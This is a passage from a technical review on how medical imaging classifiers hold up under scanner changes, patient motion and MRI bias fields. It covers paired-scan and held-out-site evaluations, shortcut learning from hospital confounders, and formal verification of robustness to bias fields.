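*Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) ran three programs that outline the hippocampus on scans from 100 of these people. The programs disagreed more as the motion became more severe, so their disagreement could help to flag bad scans. The team also tested whether the disagreement helped to recognise Alzheimer's disease, using a separate group of 150 people. Testing an Alzheimer's classifier on MR-ART itself could only reveal false alarms, because every volunteer is healthy.

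The CMRxMotion challenge applied the same idea to the heart, which moves as a person breathes. *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40 healthy volunteers were each scanned four times on one machine. They held their breath as instructed for one scan, held it for half as long for another, breathed freely for a third and breathed intensively for a fourth. The organisers took two phases of the heartbeat from each scan, giving 320 image volumes, and evaluated 22 algorithms on two tasks.

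In the first task, algorithms graded the motion as mild, intermediate or severe. The score was a weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement with the radiologists and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The ten entries ranged from −0.075, slightly worse than chance, to 0.631. The winner graded 72.5% of the volumes correctly. Most algorithms recognised mild motion well but missed many of the severe cases, which a hospital would most want to catch.

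The first task tested quality grading rather than diagnosis. Success at it doesn't imply robust diagnosis, because a quality grader should change its answer when a person moves and a diagnostic classifier should not. The second task was to outline the heart, and the organisers left out the images with severe motion because nobody could draw a reliable outline on them. A diagnostic test could keep these images, since the diagnosis from the clean scan would still apply.

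Both collections include few of the people who move most. Half of the MR-ART volunteers were about 25 or younger, and the oldest CMRxMotion volunteer was 48. In adults, head motion increases with age, as *Estimating Head Motion from MR-Images* (2023) confirms. The volunteers may also move differently from patients. *DIMA* (2025), a study of motion correction, points out that deliberate nodding differs from patients' irregular, unintended movements.

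### Slides scanned on several machines

Pathologists can scan the same glass slide on many scanners without the patient present, so they have much larger collections of paired images than exist for MRI, with real diagnoses. Slide scanners form images differently from MRI scanners, but the experiments show how changing only the scanner affects a classifier's scores.

Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, scanned slides from 384 breast cancer patients on five machines. They tested 14 encoders by training classifiers on another collection to predict tumour grade and the status of three receptors that guide treatment. The AUC mostly stayed similar across scanners, but the predicted probabilities shifted, so one threshold did not suit every machine. No encoder was reliably robust, and neither an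 encoder's size nor the amount of its training data predicted how robust it was. Gao, Kwon and Ramirez (2026), in *Distilling Pathology Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, cite other work on rescanned slides in which a fixed threshold found a different share of the positive cases on each scanner.

Results were similar for lung cancer slides. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, predicted EGFR gene mutations from 224 test specimens, each scanned on six machines. They divided the standard deviation of each specimen's scores by the absolute value of the mean score, then averaged this ratio across specimens. This coefficient of variation ranged from 0.32 to 0.45 across five encoders. After training on paired scans to make representations of the same specimen more similar, it fell to between 0.12 and 0.41, and the AUC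 rose slightly for every encoder.

The coefficient is hard to interpret because the scores are logits, which are zero when the predicted probability is 50%. Two scanners whose logits differ by 0.2 produce a coefficient of 0.5 if the logits are 0.1 and 0.3, but 0.05 if they are 2.1 and 2.3. Moving all the logits further from zero would therefore reduce the coefficient without bringing the scanners' results any closer together. The share of diagnoses that change between scanners would be easier to interpret.

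Prostate cancer grades were more stable. In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), three models graded images of the same slides from three scanners. Agreement between scanners was 0.91 to 0.96 on weighted kappa, which penalises larger disagreements more. Most slides kept their grade, and most of the others moved by one step. A one-step change can still matter to a patient, because the boundary between the two lowest grades often affects the choice between monitoring and treatment.

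Pairing the scans also makes scanner effects easier to see. In *SCORPION*, Ryu, Song and colleagues (2025) imaged each of 480 tissue regions on five scanners. When they plotted the features of all the images together, features from different scanners overlapped heavily because differences between tissues hid the differences between scanners. When they subtracted the features of the same region on a reference scanner from those of each image, the features separated clearly by scanner.

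Ryu and colleagues also recommend reporting the result for the worst pair of scanners alongside the average. In their segmentation test, the average Dice overlap between outlines from different scanners was 0.85, but only 0.76 for the worst pair. A hospital that replaced one scanner in that pair with the other would see a larger change than average.

Staining can disturb features more than scanning does. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a test in which seven encoders had to pick the matching piece of tissue from 256 candidates. They succeeded 75% to 98% of the time when only the scanner differed, and 56% to 83% when only the stain differed. The stain comparison is less clean, because different stains require neighbouring slices of tissue that don't contain exactly the same cells. Fine-tuning on matched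 images raised the success rate across scanners above 99%, even though every test condition included a scanner or stain absent from the fine-tuning. However, the pieces of tissue were not new to the encoders, which may have made the task easier.

### How well simulations match real artefacts

Simulated motion usually combines k-space lines from several head positions. Spieker, Eichhorn and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning for Retrospective Motion Correction in MRI*, point out that real movement also disturbs the magnetic field and the magnetisation left over from earlier pulses, effects that a simple simulation omits. The same nod also causes different artefacts depending on whether the scanner is acquiring the centre of k-space or its edge at the time, so a realistic simulator has to follow the order in which the scanner fills k-space.

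*Automated MRI Quality Assessment of Brain T1-weighted MRI in Clinical Data Warehouses* (Loizillon, Bottani and colleagues, 2024) is the most extensive attempt to match simulations to hospital scans. Its goal was to find unusable scans among more than 200,000 brain images from 39 hospitals. In an earlier sample, a quarter of the images were completely unusable. Poor contrast was the most common defect (41%), ahead of motion (28%) and noise (22%).

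They first measured contrast and noise in real scans that human raters had graded as clean, moderately affected or severely affected. Contrast was the difference between the average brightness of white and grey matter, divided by their sum. For noise, they divided the brightness of white matter by the standard deviation in the surrounding air. They then chose simulator settings that gave research scans similar values. They trained their networks on these simulated artefacts, and then on 3,660 real scans with human grades.

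On 385 other hospital scans, the system detected bad images with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on bad and acceptable images) of 87%, 3.5 percentage points higher than the team's earlier system without simulations. For moderate quality, it reached 79%, a gain of 5 points. Simulated artefacts therefore seem to share useful features with real ones, but the final system also used thousands of real examples, and gains this small on 385 scans could be partly due to chance. The team simulated no bias fields, and their networks graded image quality, so the result doesn't show that a diagnostic classifier reacts to simulated and real artefacts in the same way.

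Ryu and colleagues tested transfer more cleanly, though for outlining tissue rather than classifying images. They trained networks on images with artificially altered colours and textures, without using any paired scans. With the best method, agreement between real scanners rose from 0.85 to 0.90, and from 0.76 to 0.85 for the worst pair. That method swapped low spatial frequencies between training images, and these are the frequencies that a bias field mainly changes.

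To compare simulated and real motion directly, an experimenter would run one classifier on a clean scan, a copy with simulated motion and a scan with real motion, all from the same person. Suitable scans exist, since *DIMA* used four simulated versions of each clean MR-ART scan alongside the scans with real motion. Patients would be better subjects than volunteers because their movement is unplanned. *Removing Motion Artifact in MRI by Using a Perceptual Loss* (2026) describes rescanning patients within 30 minutes of a scan with visible motion, but this leaves out patients who cannot lie still the second time.

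### Few people, far from the threshold

Tests on small groups can miss even common failures. If a classifier gives the same answer on two scanners for all 20 volunteers, the true share of changed answers could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If the same were true of 384 people, the number in the breast cancer study, the limit would be below 1%.

Testing on healthy volunteers may also overstate how stable a classifier is in patients. If a new scanner raises every score by 0.10 and the threshold is 0.50, only people with original scores between 0.40 and 0.50 change diagnosis. They might make up 2% of healthy young volunteers but 15% of patients at a memory clinic, many of whom have mild or uncertain disease.

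None of these MRI experiments changed the bias field alone. Some scanners can save the same acquisition with and without the manufacturer's correction for coil sensitivity. The two images then have identical anatomy, motion and pulse timing but different brightness gradients. Running a diagnostic classifier on such pairs from patients would measure its response to a real bias field, at least for the coils and head positions in the sample.

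## Accuracy on scanners left out of training

Tests on a held-out scanner, one that supplied no training data, can include hundreds of patients with known diagnoses because patients don't have to travel between machines, as they do in most repeated-scan tests. The drawback is that each scanner images different people.

### Ways to leave a scanner out

In a leave-one-site-out test, researchers train a classifier on data from all sites but one, test it on the site left out, and repeat this until each site has been left out once. *Multimodal Connectome Fusion via Cross-Attention for Autism Spectrum Disorder Classification* (2026) used this design for 17 sites in ABIDE-I, a public collection of brain scans of people with and without autism. Average accuracy was 82.0%, but some of the test groups were very small. The 86.7% accuracy at one site corresponds to 13 correct answers out of 15, and the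 81.8% at another to 9 out of 11. The 95% confidence interval for the first score runs from about 60% to 98%, so these scores are too imprecise to show which sites are harder.

The AUC also depends on how the sites are combined. Suppose healthy people score 0.2 and patients 0.4 at one hospital, while healthy people score 0.5 and patients 0.7 at another of the same size. The AUC is 1 at each hospital, but 0.75 if the experimenter pools the scores, because healthy people at the second hospital score higher than patients at the first. The average AUC within hospitals does not reflect this shift and the pooled AUC does, so both are worth reporting.

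Other designs leave out every scanner from one vendor, or every scanner of one field strength. The most common test in dementia research uses an external cohort, where the classifier is trained on one study and tested on participants from another. The two studies usually differ in recruitment and diagnostic rules as well as scanners. *A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (2025) describes a test that removes patient differences by using one phantom on 13 CT scanners. The test leaves out one scanner and trains the model on between 1 and 12 of the others. A second procedure varies the amount of training data regardless of scanner. Comparing the two helps to show whether a model improves because it was trained on data from more scanners or only because it was trained on more images.

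The new hospital's data must also play no part in development. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes domain adaptation, which uses some data from the new hospital, from domain generalisation, which uses none. Only the second leaves the scanner fully held out. Developers can also tune a model to a test set by trying many versions on it. In *AdaptAD*, Lepcha, Martin and colleagues (2026) guarded against this by locking their Alzheimer's model with cryptographic hashes before a single test on an external cohort.

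### What else changes with the scanner

Huang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of difference between hospitals. In covariate shift, the images change, for example because of a new scanner. In label shift, the disease becomes more or less common. In concept shift, the relation between image and diagnosis changes, for example because doctors apply different criteria. Only covariate shift involves the scanner, but all three can affect the score.

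Suppose a classifier detects 95% of patients with moderate dementia and 70% of those with mild dementia, and correctly clears 90% of healthy people, whatever the scanner. At the training hospital, 80% of the patients with dementia have moderate disease and the rest have mild disease. At the new hospital, only 20% have moderate disease, and a smaller share of the people scanned have dementia. Balanced accuracy, which averages the rates for patients and healthy people, falls from 90% to 82.5%. This drop comes entirely from the higher proportion of mild cases among the patients, because balanced accuracy doesn't depend on the share of people scanned who are ill.

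| | Training hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are ill | 50% | 20% |
| Patients detected | 90% | 75% |
| Healthy people cleared | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 90% | 82.5% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 87% |
| Positive results that are correct | 90% | 65% |

The scanner has no effect in this example, yet every overall score falls, and by very different amounts. If the new scanner also shifted all the classifier's outputs relative to the threshold, the accuracy would change again.

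Reweighting tries to remove the part that comes from the patients. Each person in the new hospital with characteristics z gets the weight

w(z) = P_training(z) / P_new(z)

where the two probabilities are the shares of such people at each hospital. In the example, each patient with moderate disease gets a weight of 80/20 = 4, and each patient with mild disease a weight of 20/80 = 0.25. The share of patients detected is then 90% again, which correctly shows that the scanner did no harm. The price is precision, because a few people dominate the result. With these weights, 100 patients give about as much information as 31 unweighted ones. Reweighting also corrects only for characteristics that the hospitals recorded.

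Matching and stratification both compare scans that are similar to each other. *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) compared how well programs that look for abnormal tissue, including stroke damage, performed on scans from seen and unseen scanners. It divided the stroke scans into four groups by the amount of damage. About 22% of the scans from seen scanners were in the group with the least damage, compared with 15% of those from unseen scanners. Large areas of damage are usually easier to find, so a comparison without these groups would probably have made the programs look better on unseen scanners than they were.

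A classifier can score lower on a new cohort because the cohort is harder to classify, rather than because the scanners are unfamiliar. In *Reproducible evaluation of classification methods in Alzheimer's disease* (2018), Samper-González, Burgos and colleagues trained linear classifiers on voxel features from ADNI scans to separate people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people. Balanced accuracy was 0.87 within ADNI, 0.87 on the Australian cohort AIBL, and 0.76 on the American cohort OASIS. However, classifiers trained on OASIS itself scored only 0.70 there. With training sets of equal size, the ADNI and OASIS classifiers both scored 0.67 on OASIS. OASIS was harder to classify, perhaps because 70 of its 100 patients had the mildest grade of dementia, compared with about half in ADNI.

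A classifier's accuracy on scans from a hospital left out of training needs to be compared with the accuracy of a similar classifier trained on that hospital's own data. If the two are equal, there is little sign that the change of hospital reduced accuracy.

Samper-González and colleagues also compared field strengths and found, for the same diagnosis, a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on 1.5 T scans and 0.88 on 3 T scans. They considered this unsurprising because 3 T images should have less noise relative to the signal. They trained on both field strengths and separated the scores only afterwards, so the comparison does not test accuracy on a field strength left out of training. Most participants in the first phase of ADNI had 1.5 T scans, while those in later phases had 3 T scans, so the two groups also differed in who took part and when. With features averaged over brain regions, the gap shrank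 to 0.01. The widest gap, 0.62 against 0.71, came from using regional features to predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia. Accuracy on this task depends heavily on how early in the disease a study recruits people, so noise may have little to do with the gap.

### The scanner's signature

Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, tested whether careful preprocessing hides the scanner differences that a classifier could exploit. They used brain scans of 296 people from each of two British studies, Cam-CAN and UK Biobank, matched by age and sex. Both studies used 3 T Siemens scanners with similar settings. Glocker and colleagues removed the skull, corrected the bias field with N4, aligned the brains and normalised the brightness. The images then looked alike, but a simple classifier still identified the study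 correctly for 97% of them. The study could also be identified from maps of grey matter, which contain no raw brightness, in 80% to 97% of cases.

They then trained classifiers to recognise a person's sex. They aligned the brain images in two ways. One kept differences in brain size, and the other largely removed them by stretching every image to a standard brain shape.

| Training and test data | Size kept | Size removed |
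|---|---|---|
| Cam-CAN only | 81.4% | 77.7% |
| UK Biobank only | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |
| Both, with women only from Cam-CAN and men only from UK Biobank | 94.6% | 99.0% |

The classifiers lost only about 3 percentage points on the other study's scans when they could use brain size, a strong cue that hardly depends on the scanner. Without it, they lost 7 and 16 points. How much accuracy a classifier loses on a new scanner therefore depends on what else in the image it can use. In the last row, where the data were pooled and sex coincided with the study, recognising the scanner was enough to get nearly every answer right, and this produced high scores on an ordinary test using a random part of the same data.

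Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, found that the site of a brain scan can be identified without fine detail. Rahbar shrank scans from six ABIDE-I sites to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, and a linear classifier predicted the site with a score of 0.95, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting sex from the same images scored only 0.33. An encoder with random weights preserved the site information as well as two pretrained ones did. Adjusting the encoders' features for age, sex and diagnosis barely changed the result, although unrecorded differences such as head motion could still contribute. Rahbar did not correct the bias field, which survives such shrinking because it is smooth. Overall contrast and head position also survive, so the experiment doesn't show which of them identifies the site.

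Being able to identify the scanner from a classifier's features doesn't prove that the scanner harms the classifier. Rahbar repeatedly trained a linear classifier to identify the site from one encoder's features, then deleted the directions it used. The site score fell from 0.94 to 0.07. Balanced accuracy at recognising sex on held-out sites rose from 0.58 to 0.63, but the gain was not significant. This is a weak test because the original features contained little information about sex, but it shows that a developer can make scanners nearly indistinguishable to a linear classifier without gaining much accuracy on new ones. When Rahbar deleted the site directions at every stage of a segmentation network, Dice overlap on held-out sites fell from 0.84 to 0.18. Deleting random directions had almost no effect, so the directions that revealed the site evidently also carried information about anatomy.

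The scanner signature also appears outside MRI. Carloni and colleagues plotted the features of their rescanned lung cancer slides in two dimensions. For four of five pathology encoders, the slides grouped more by scanner than by specimen. The fifth encoder looked unaffected in the plot, but its predictions still became more consistent after training on paired scans.

### Shortcuts in hospital archives

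In routine care, how a patient is scanned can depend on the suspected disease. For example, a doctor who suspects a tumour may order a contrast agent, and confused patients may move more during the scan. A classifier can learn these differences instead of the signs of disease, which is known as shortcut learning.

*Evaluation of MRI-based machine learning approaches for computer-aided diagnosis of dementia* (2023) measured the effect in a data warehouse covering 39 hospitals in the Paris area. The diagnoses came from the codes hospitals assign to patients. Differences in image quality and contrast agent use between the diagnostic groups in the training data raised balanced accuracy by more than 17 percentage points. After the researchers removed these differences, the classifiers did very poorly, and in every case considerably worse than on ADNI.

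Testing a classifier at a hospital left out of training doesn't necessarily reveal that it relies on a shortcut, such as treating contrast agent as a sign of disease. If doctors throughout a city use contrast agent for the same reasons, the shortcut also works at the new hospital and inflates the score there as well as at the training hospitals. The shortcut would fail only where doctors use contrast agent differently. Detecting it requires comparing patients and controls with the same scan quality and the same use of contrast agent, as the Paris researchers did.

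Age differences between patients and others can also inflate accuracy. *Adversarial confound regression and uncertainty measurements to classify heterogeneous clinical MRI* describes a network trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease in routine scans from the Mass General Brigham hospitals in the United States while suppressing the influence of confounders. Its accuracy was 90.2% overall but 79.2% on age-matched data, so part of the higher figure probably came from the age gap. The system also declined to judge scans that looked unfamiliar, and gave an answer for only 29.4% of all scans. Such a system may still be useful to a radiologist, but the 90.2% does not show how accurate it would be if it had to judge every scan.

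### One good clinic and one bad one

Mårtensson, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data*, removed several of these confounders. Their network, AVRA, rates shrinkage of the medial temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus, from 0 to 4 rather than diagnosing a disease. A single neuroradiologist had rated all 3,117 scans, so differences between doctors could not affect the comparison. When they added scans from a new source to the training set, they removed ADNI scans with the same ratings to keep the number of scans and the mix of ratings constant.

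When the network was trained only on ADNI scans, its agreement with the neuroradiologist, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.70 on other ADNI scans and 0.72 on AddNeuroMed, a European study with a compatible scanning protocol. Agreement was 0.34 at one European clinic and 0.67 at another. Each clinic used a single 3 T scanner that had supplied no training data, and the neuroradiologist's ratings had a similar spread at both. Someone who tested the network only at the second clinic could have wrongly concluded that it was ready for use elsewhere.

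The network systematically rated the shrinkage too low at the bad clinic, where the tissue contrast was visibly different. Adding training scans from other clinics, but none from this one, raised agreement there from 0.34 to 0.58 and cut the mean squared error from 0.75 to 0.36. At the good clinic, agreement slipped from 0.67 to 0.64. The network received unprocessed scans, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss of accuracy N4 or better normalisation would have prevented.

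Differences between diseases seem to have mattered less. The ADNI-trained network's agreement with the neuroradiologist was 0.51 for patients with Alzheimer's disease at the European clinics, but 0.63 for dementia with Lewy bodies and 0.69 for Parkinson's dementia, neither of which was in its training data. Mårtensson and colleagues suggest that agreement was lower for the Alzheimer's patients because they had more brain shrinkage, and the network's ratings were furthest off for severe cases.

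### Brain MRI results from 2025 and 2026

Recent external tests have given encouraging scores, but it is often unclear how much the scanners differed from those used in training. Lepcha and colleagues trained a classifier on 597 people from ADNI to distinguish healthy people, mild cognitive impairment and Alzheimer's disease. Its average AUC was 0.745 within ADNI and 0.780 on 988 people from the OASIS-3 cohort. New scanners are unlikely to have made the task easier, so the rise probably reflects differences in the patients or in how diagnoses were defined. The AUC on OASIS-3 was 0.804 when the labels came from a standard dementia rating, so the definitions clearly had some effect.

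*LoV3D* (2026) tested a model that assesses the volumes of brain regions and then reasons about the patient's condition. On MIRIAD, whose scans all came from one 1.5 T scanner in London, it classified 95.4% correctly. All 24 errors were scans of healthy people that it labelled as mild impairment. MIRIAD contains twice as many patients as healthy people, which raises the accuracy of a model that errs in this direction. Balanced accuracy works out at about 93%. On AIBL, accuracy was 82.9% and balanced accuracy 74.2%. AIBL used ADNI's own pulse sequence, as Samper-González and colleagues note, so it is a mild test for models developed on ADNI, and MIRIAD adds only one more scanner. *LoV3D* therefore goes too far in taking its results as a sign that the encoder has learned anatomy that doesn't depend on the scanner.

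A direct test between vendors gave much lower scores. Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026), in *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, trained Alzheimer's classifiers on 1,042 people with Siemens scans and tested them on 260 people with GE scans, all from ADNI. Balanced accuracy was 0.60 with the scans themselves and 0.65 when another network first turned each scan into a map of anatomy meant to exclude contrast, but the difference was not statistically significant. The maps improved accuracy by about 12% when training and test scans came from the same vendor, so they may just make the disease easier to recognise. The result is therefore not good evidence that the maps protect against a change of vendor.

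Bhalerao, Gillis and colleagues (2025), in *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets*, tested a classifier that decides whether a scan is good enough to use, splitting the data into training and test sets in several ways. Balanced accuracy was 87.7% when training and test scans came from the same mixture of sites, 78.2% when they left one site out of training, and 77.7% when they left out field strengths or manufacturers. The loss of about 10 points may reflect differences in the human ratings as well as in the scanners, because a classifier trained on one rating standard would lose accuracy under another even if the scanners were identical. One rater graded the scans in one dataset, and pairs of analysts graded those in another. For ADNI, the researchers rejected scans with a grade of 3 out of 4, which ADNI's own analysts consider acceptable.

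Results on scanners left out of training would be easier to interpret if the same diagnostic model were tested in several ways. *On the reliability of deep learning-based classification for Alzheimer's disease* describes a model trained on 3,957 people in South Korea and tested on other cohorts, on groups of scans from three vendors, and on ten people scanned at two centres. Ten pairs of scans are too few for a precise estimate, but they allow a comparison within the same patients, which the larger tests cannot provide.

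### Does simulated damage predict a real change of hospital?

In *CRS-Bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 15 encoders on both artificially damaged images and X-rays from a new hospital. Some encoders were pretrained on everyday photographs and others on medical images. They froze each encoder and trained a small linear classifier on its features for three tasks: skin lesions, diabetic eye disease and 14 findings on chest X-rays. They trained the chest X-ray classifiers on CheXpert, a collection from a Californian hospital, then applied them without retraining to MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital.

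The simulated damage consisted of blur, JPEG compression, lower contrast, Rician noise and cropping, each at three severities. The benchmark has no bias field. For each kind of damage, Lin and colleagues calculated the relative drop

δ = (AUC_clean − AUC_damaged) / AUC_clean

and counted any improvement as zero. The robustness score for chest X-rays is 1 minus the average of three numbers: the mean δ, the worst δ and the relative drop on MIMIC-CXR. For skin and eye images, which had no second hospital, only the first two count.

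Average AUC fell from about 0.77 on CheXpert to 0.717 on MIMIC-CXR for medical encoders, and from about 0.71 to 0.540 for general ones. The general encoders therefore lost about three times as much, which no one would have expected from their CheXpert scores. Medical pretraining did not guarantee good accuracy at the second hospital, since LLaVA-Med, a medical model that handles images and text, fell to 0.504. The comparison also favours two of the medical encoders, BioViL and CheXzero, because they were pretrained on MIMIC-CXR and only the small classifier on top had not been trained on that hospital's data.

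Lin and colleagues did not report whether the encoders most robust to simulated damage also lost the least performance on MIMIC-CXR. The closest evidence is their overall reliability score, which combines robustness with AUC on clean images, calibration and the ability to learn from few labels. Calculated without the MIMIC-CXR results, this score had a rank correlation of 0.53 with AUC on MIMIC-CXR (95% interval roughly 0 to 0.8), compared with 0.86 for AUC on clean CheXpert images alone (roughly 0.6 to 0.96). The intervals are wide because the comparison includes only 15 encoders.

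Clean accuracy would therefore have been a better guide than the combined score for a developer choosing the best encoder for the Boston hospital. Simulated damage could still be a useful predictor, since robustness was only one of the score's four components and two of the three datasets did not involve X-rays. The correlations also concern the AUC reached at the new hospital, not the size of the drop, so an encoder with a high initial AUC could lose a lot and still rank first.

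When Lin and colleagues calculated robustness from simulated damage alone, the benchmark's overall ranking barely changed (Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings, was 0.96), but this does not show that the simulations agree with the real change of hospital. The hospital change had contributed only a third of one component of the ranking, for one of three datasets, so removing it could hardly have altered the ranking whether or not it agreed with the simulations.

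The simulations did show a problem with calibration, which AUC does not measure. On damaged skin images, the medical encoders MedGemma and MedSigLIP still ranked cases well, but their calibration error rose by 0.113 and 0.094. The same damage to chest X-rays raised no encoder's calibration error by more than 0.038. The same encoder can therefore be more sensitive to an artefact in one task than in another, which is a reason to be cautious about applying any of these results to brain MRI.

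Answering this directly would require ranking the encoders by how much their performance drops under simulated perturbations on CheXpert and by how much it drops on MIMIC-CXR, then comparing the two rankings. Even a strong match would be hard to attribute to the scanners, because the two hospitals also differ in patients, protocols and labelling.

### What a good score leaves open

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates diagnostic software as a medical device. For several types of radiology software, its rules require the labelling to summarise performance tests, including analyses by relevant confounders such as imaging equipment. These analyses can reveal a scanner on which the software performs badly, but they do not have to include a scanner left out of training. For example, Samper-González and colleagues compared performance on 1.5 T and 3 T scans, and both field strengths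 were in the training data.

A good score on a held-out scanner is evidence about that scanner, with its current software, settings and patients. Results on the next scanner may be closer to those from the clinic where performance was poor in the study by Mårtensson and colleagues than to those from the clinic where it was good, and most studies leave out too few scanners to estimate how likely that is. The same scanner can also change after a software upgrade or a new head coil. Huang and colleagues reviewed 83 studies of methods for handling such differences. Most examined changes of equipment or, less often, of hospital, and few examined changes over time.

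Testing a classifier on a scanner left out of training does not isolate the effect of any one scanner property. The new scanner may have a stronger bias field, different tissue contrast, less noise and thinner slices all at once. If accuracy falls by 10 points, the bias field may have caused all of the loss or none of it, and if accuracy stays the same, lower noise may have offset the harm from a stronger bias field. To separate these effects, an experimenter could measure the bias field on the new scanner, apply it to scans from the training hospital and run the classifier again, then do the same for noise and resolution. This would keep the patients and labels fixed while simulating artefacts at strengths measured on a real scanner.

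## Proving that no bias field in a given range changes the answer

A verifier is a program that tries to prove mathematically that a classifier gives the same answer for one image under every bias field in an exactly defined range. Such a proof rules out failures that a search might miss. It also isolates the effect of the bias field, which a test on a new scanner cannot do, but its result is narrower because it applies only to that image and that range.

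Standard verifiers try to prove that a network's answer cannot change when each input varies independently between its own lower and upper limits. This set of allowed inputs is called a box. A box suits pixel noise, where every pixel can change on its own, but not a bias field, where neighbouring pixels change together.

### Sixteen numbers instead of thousands of pixels

Henriksen, Hammernik and colleagues (2021), in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers*, found a way to turn a range of bias fields into a box. For a two-dimensional image of n × m pixels, the gain at row i and column j is a polynomial:

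f(i, j) = Σ aₜᵤ · (i/n)ᵗ · (j/m)ᵘ, summed over t, u = 0, 1, 2, 3

The 16 coefficients aₜᵤ fix the whole field. Multiplying the image x by the field gives

x′(i, j) = Σ aₜᵤ · [ x(i, j) · (i/n)ᵗ · (j/m)ᵘ ]

For a given image, everything in the square brackets is a known number. Each altered pixel is therefore a weighted sum of the 16 coefficients, and an ordinary network layer computes exactly such sums:

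x′ = W·a

The matrix W has one row per pixel and one column per coefficient, so for a slice of 128 × 128 pixels and 16 coefficients it is 16,384 × 16. Placing this layer in front of the classifier gives a network that takes the coefficients as input. A box of coefficients then describes a range of bias fields, and a standard verifier can check the network over that box. The scan is built into W, so each test image needs its own version of the layer, but the classifier stays the same.

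The method relies on the polynomial multiplying the image directly. TorchIO's simulator uses the exponential of a polynomial instead, which would make the pixel values depend nonlinearly on the coefficients. Henriksen and Lomuscio, who later used the same layer to train networks whose robustness is easier to prove, also allow a second polynomial that is added to the image. They keep brightness between 0 and 1 with a short clipping step built from operations that verifiers already support. Neither addition causes difficulty for the method.

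In both studies, a single number, ε, sets the range of fields. The constant term a₀₀ lies between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and each of the other 15 coefficients lies between −ε/15 and ε/15. In the corner where i/n and j/m both equal 1, the gain is the sum of all 16 coefficients and ranges from 1 − 2ε to 1 + 2ε. For ε = 0.06, that is 0.88 to 1.12. In the opposite corner, where both equal 0, the gain is just the constant term and ranges from 0.94 to 1.06.

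Much of the range from 0.88 to 1.12 comes from making the whole image brighter or darker, so gain varies less within a single field than in a "20%" field, where it runs from 0.9 to 1.1. Between any two points of an image, each of the 15 varying terms changes by at most ε/15, so the gain changes by at most ε. With ε = 0.06, the highest gain in a single field is at most 1.07 times the lowest, compared with 1.22 for a "20%" field. A field that darkens from left to right in the same way in every row can use only three of the coefficients, so its gain can change by at most 3 × 0.004 = 0.012, or about 1%.

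Raising ε doesn't solve this, because including a left-to-right change of 0.2 would require an ε of 1, which would also allow the constant term to be zero and turn the image black. It would be better to limit each coefficient separately, and Henriksen and Lomuscio point out that verifiers allow this. The limits could come from polynomials fitted to bias fields measured on real scanners.

### A proof for two pixels

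A simple example is a classifier that takes only two pixels as input, subtracts the second from the first and outputs "diseased" if the result is positive. For pixels of 0.5 and 0.4, the score is 0.1. A bias field multiplies the first pixel by a₀ and the second by a₀ + a₁, where a₀ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and a₁ between −0.1 and 0.1.

Verifiers that use bound propagation start with limits on a network's inputs and calculate guaranteed limits on the outputs of each layer. The simplest version gives every number its own interval. For example, a classifier might subtract a second pixel from a first and answer "diseased" if the score is positive. If the first pixel lies between 0.45 and 0.55, and the second is 0.4 multiplied by a gain between 0.8 and 1.2, the second lies between 0.32 and 0.48. The lowest possible score is then 0.45 − 0.48 = −0.03. Since this is negative, the intervals don't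 prove that the answer stays "diseased".

No field in the range actually produces a score of −0.03, because a₀ would have to be 0.9 for the first pixel and 1.1 for the second. Symbolic bound propagation avoids this mistake by carrying formulas through the network instead of intervals:

score = 0.5·a₀ − 0.4·(a₀ + a₁) = 0.1·a₀ − 0.4·a₁

The score is lowest at a₀ = 0.9 and a₁ = 0.1, where it is 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05. It is positive for every field in the range, so the answer cannot change.

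For a whole layer with weights W and constants b, the interval method calculates

lowest output = W₊·l + W₋·u + b

highest output = W₊·u + W₋·l + b

where l and u are the lower and upper limits of the inputs, W₊ contains only the positive weights and W₋ only the negative ones. Henriksen and Lomuscio prove that for a uniform brightness shift, these intervals give exactly the same result as for pixel noise of the same size. The intervals discard the fact that all pixels move together, so they can establish robustness to the shift only if they also establish it for the noise, which is a much harder condition to meet.

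Formulas stay exact only while the network is linear. Most image classifiers apply a ReLU after each layer, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If a ReLU's input is certain to be positive or certain to be negative, its output is still a simple formula. If the input could be anything from −1 to 3, the verifier encloses the bend at zero between two straight lines. The upper line rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 3 at an input of 3, so at an input of 0 it allows an output of 0.75, although the true output is 0. This looseness accumulates from layer to layer, and in a large network the final bounds can be too loose to prove anything, even if the classifier is robust.

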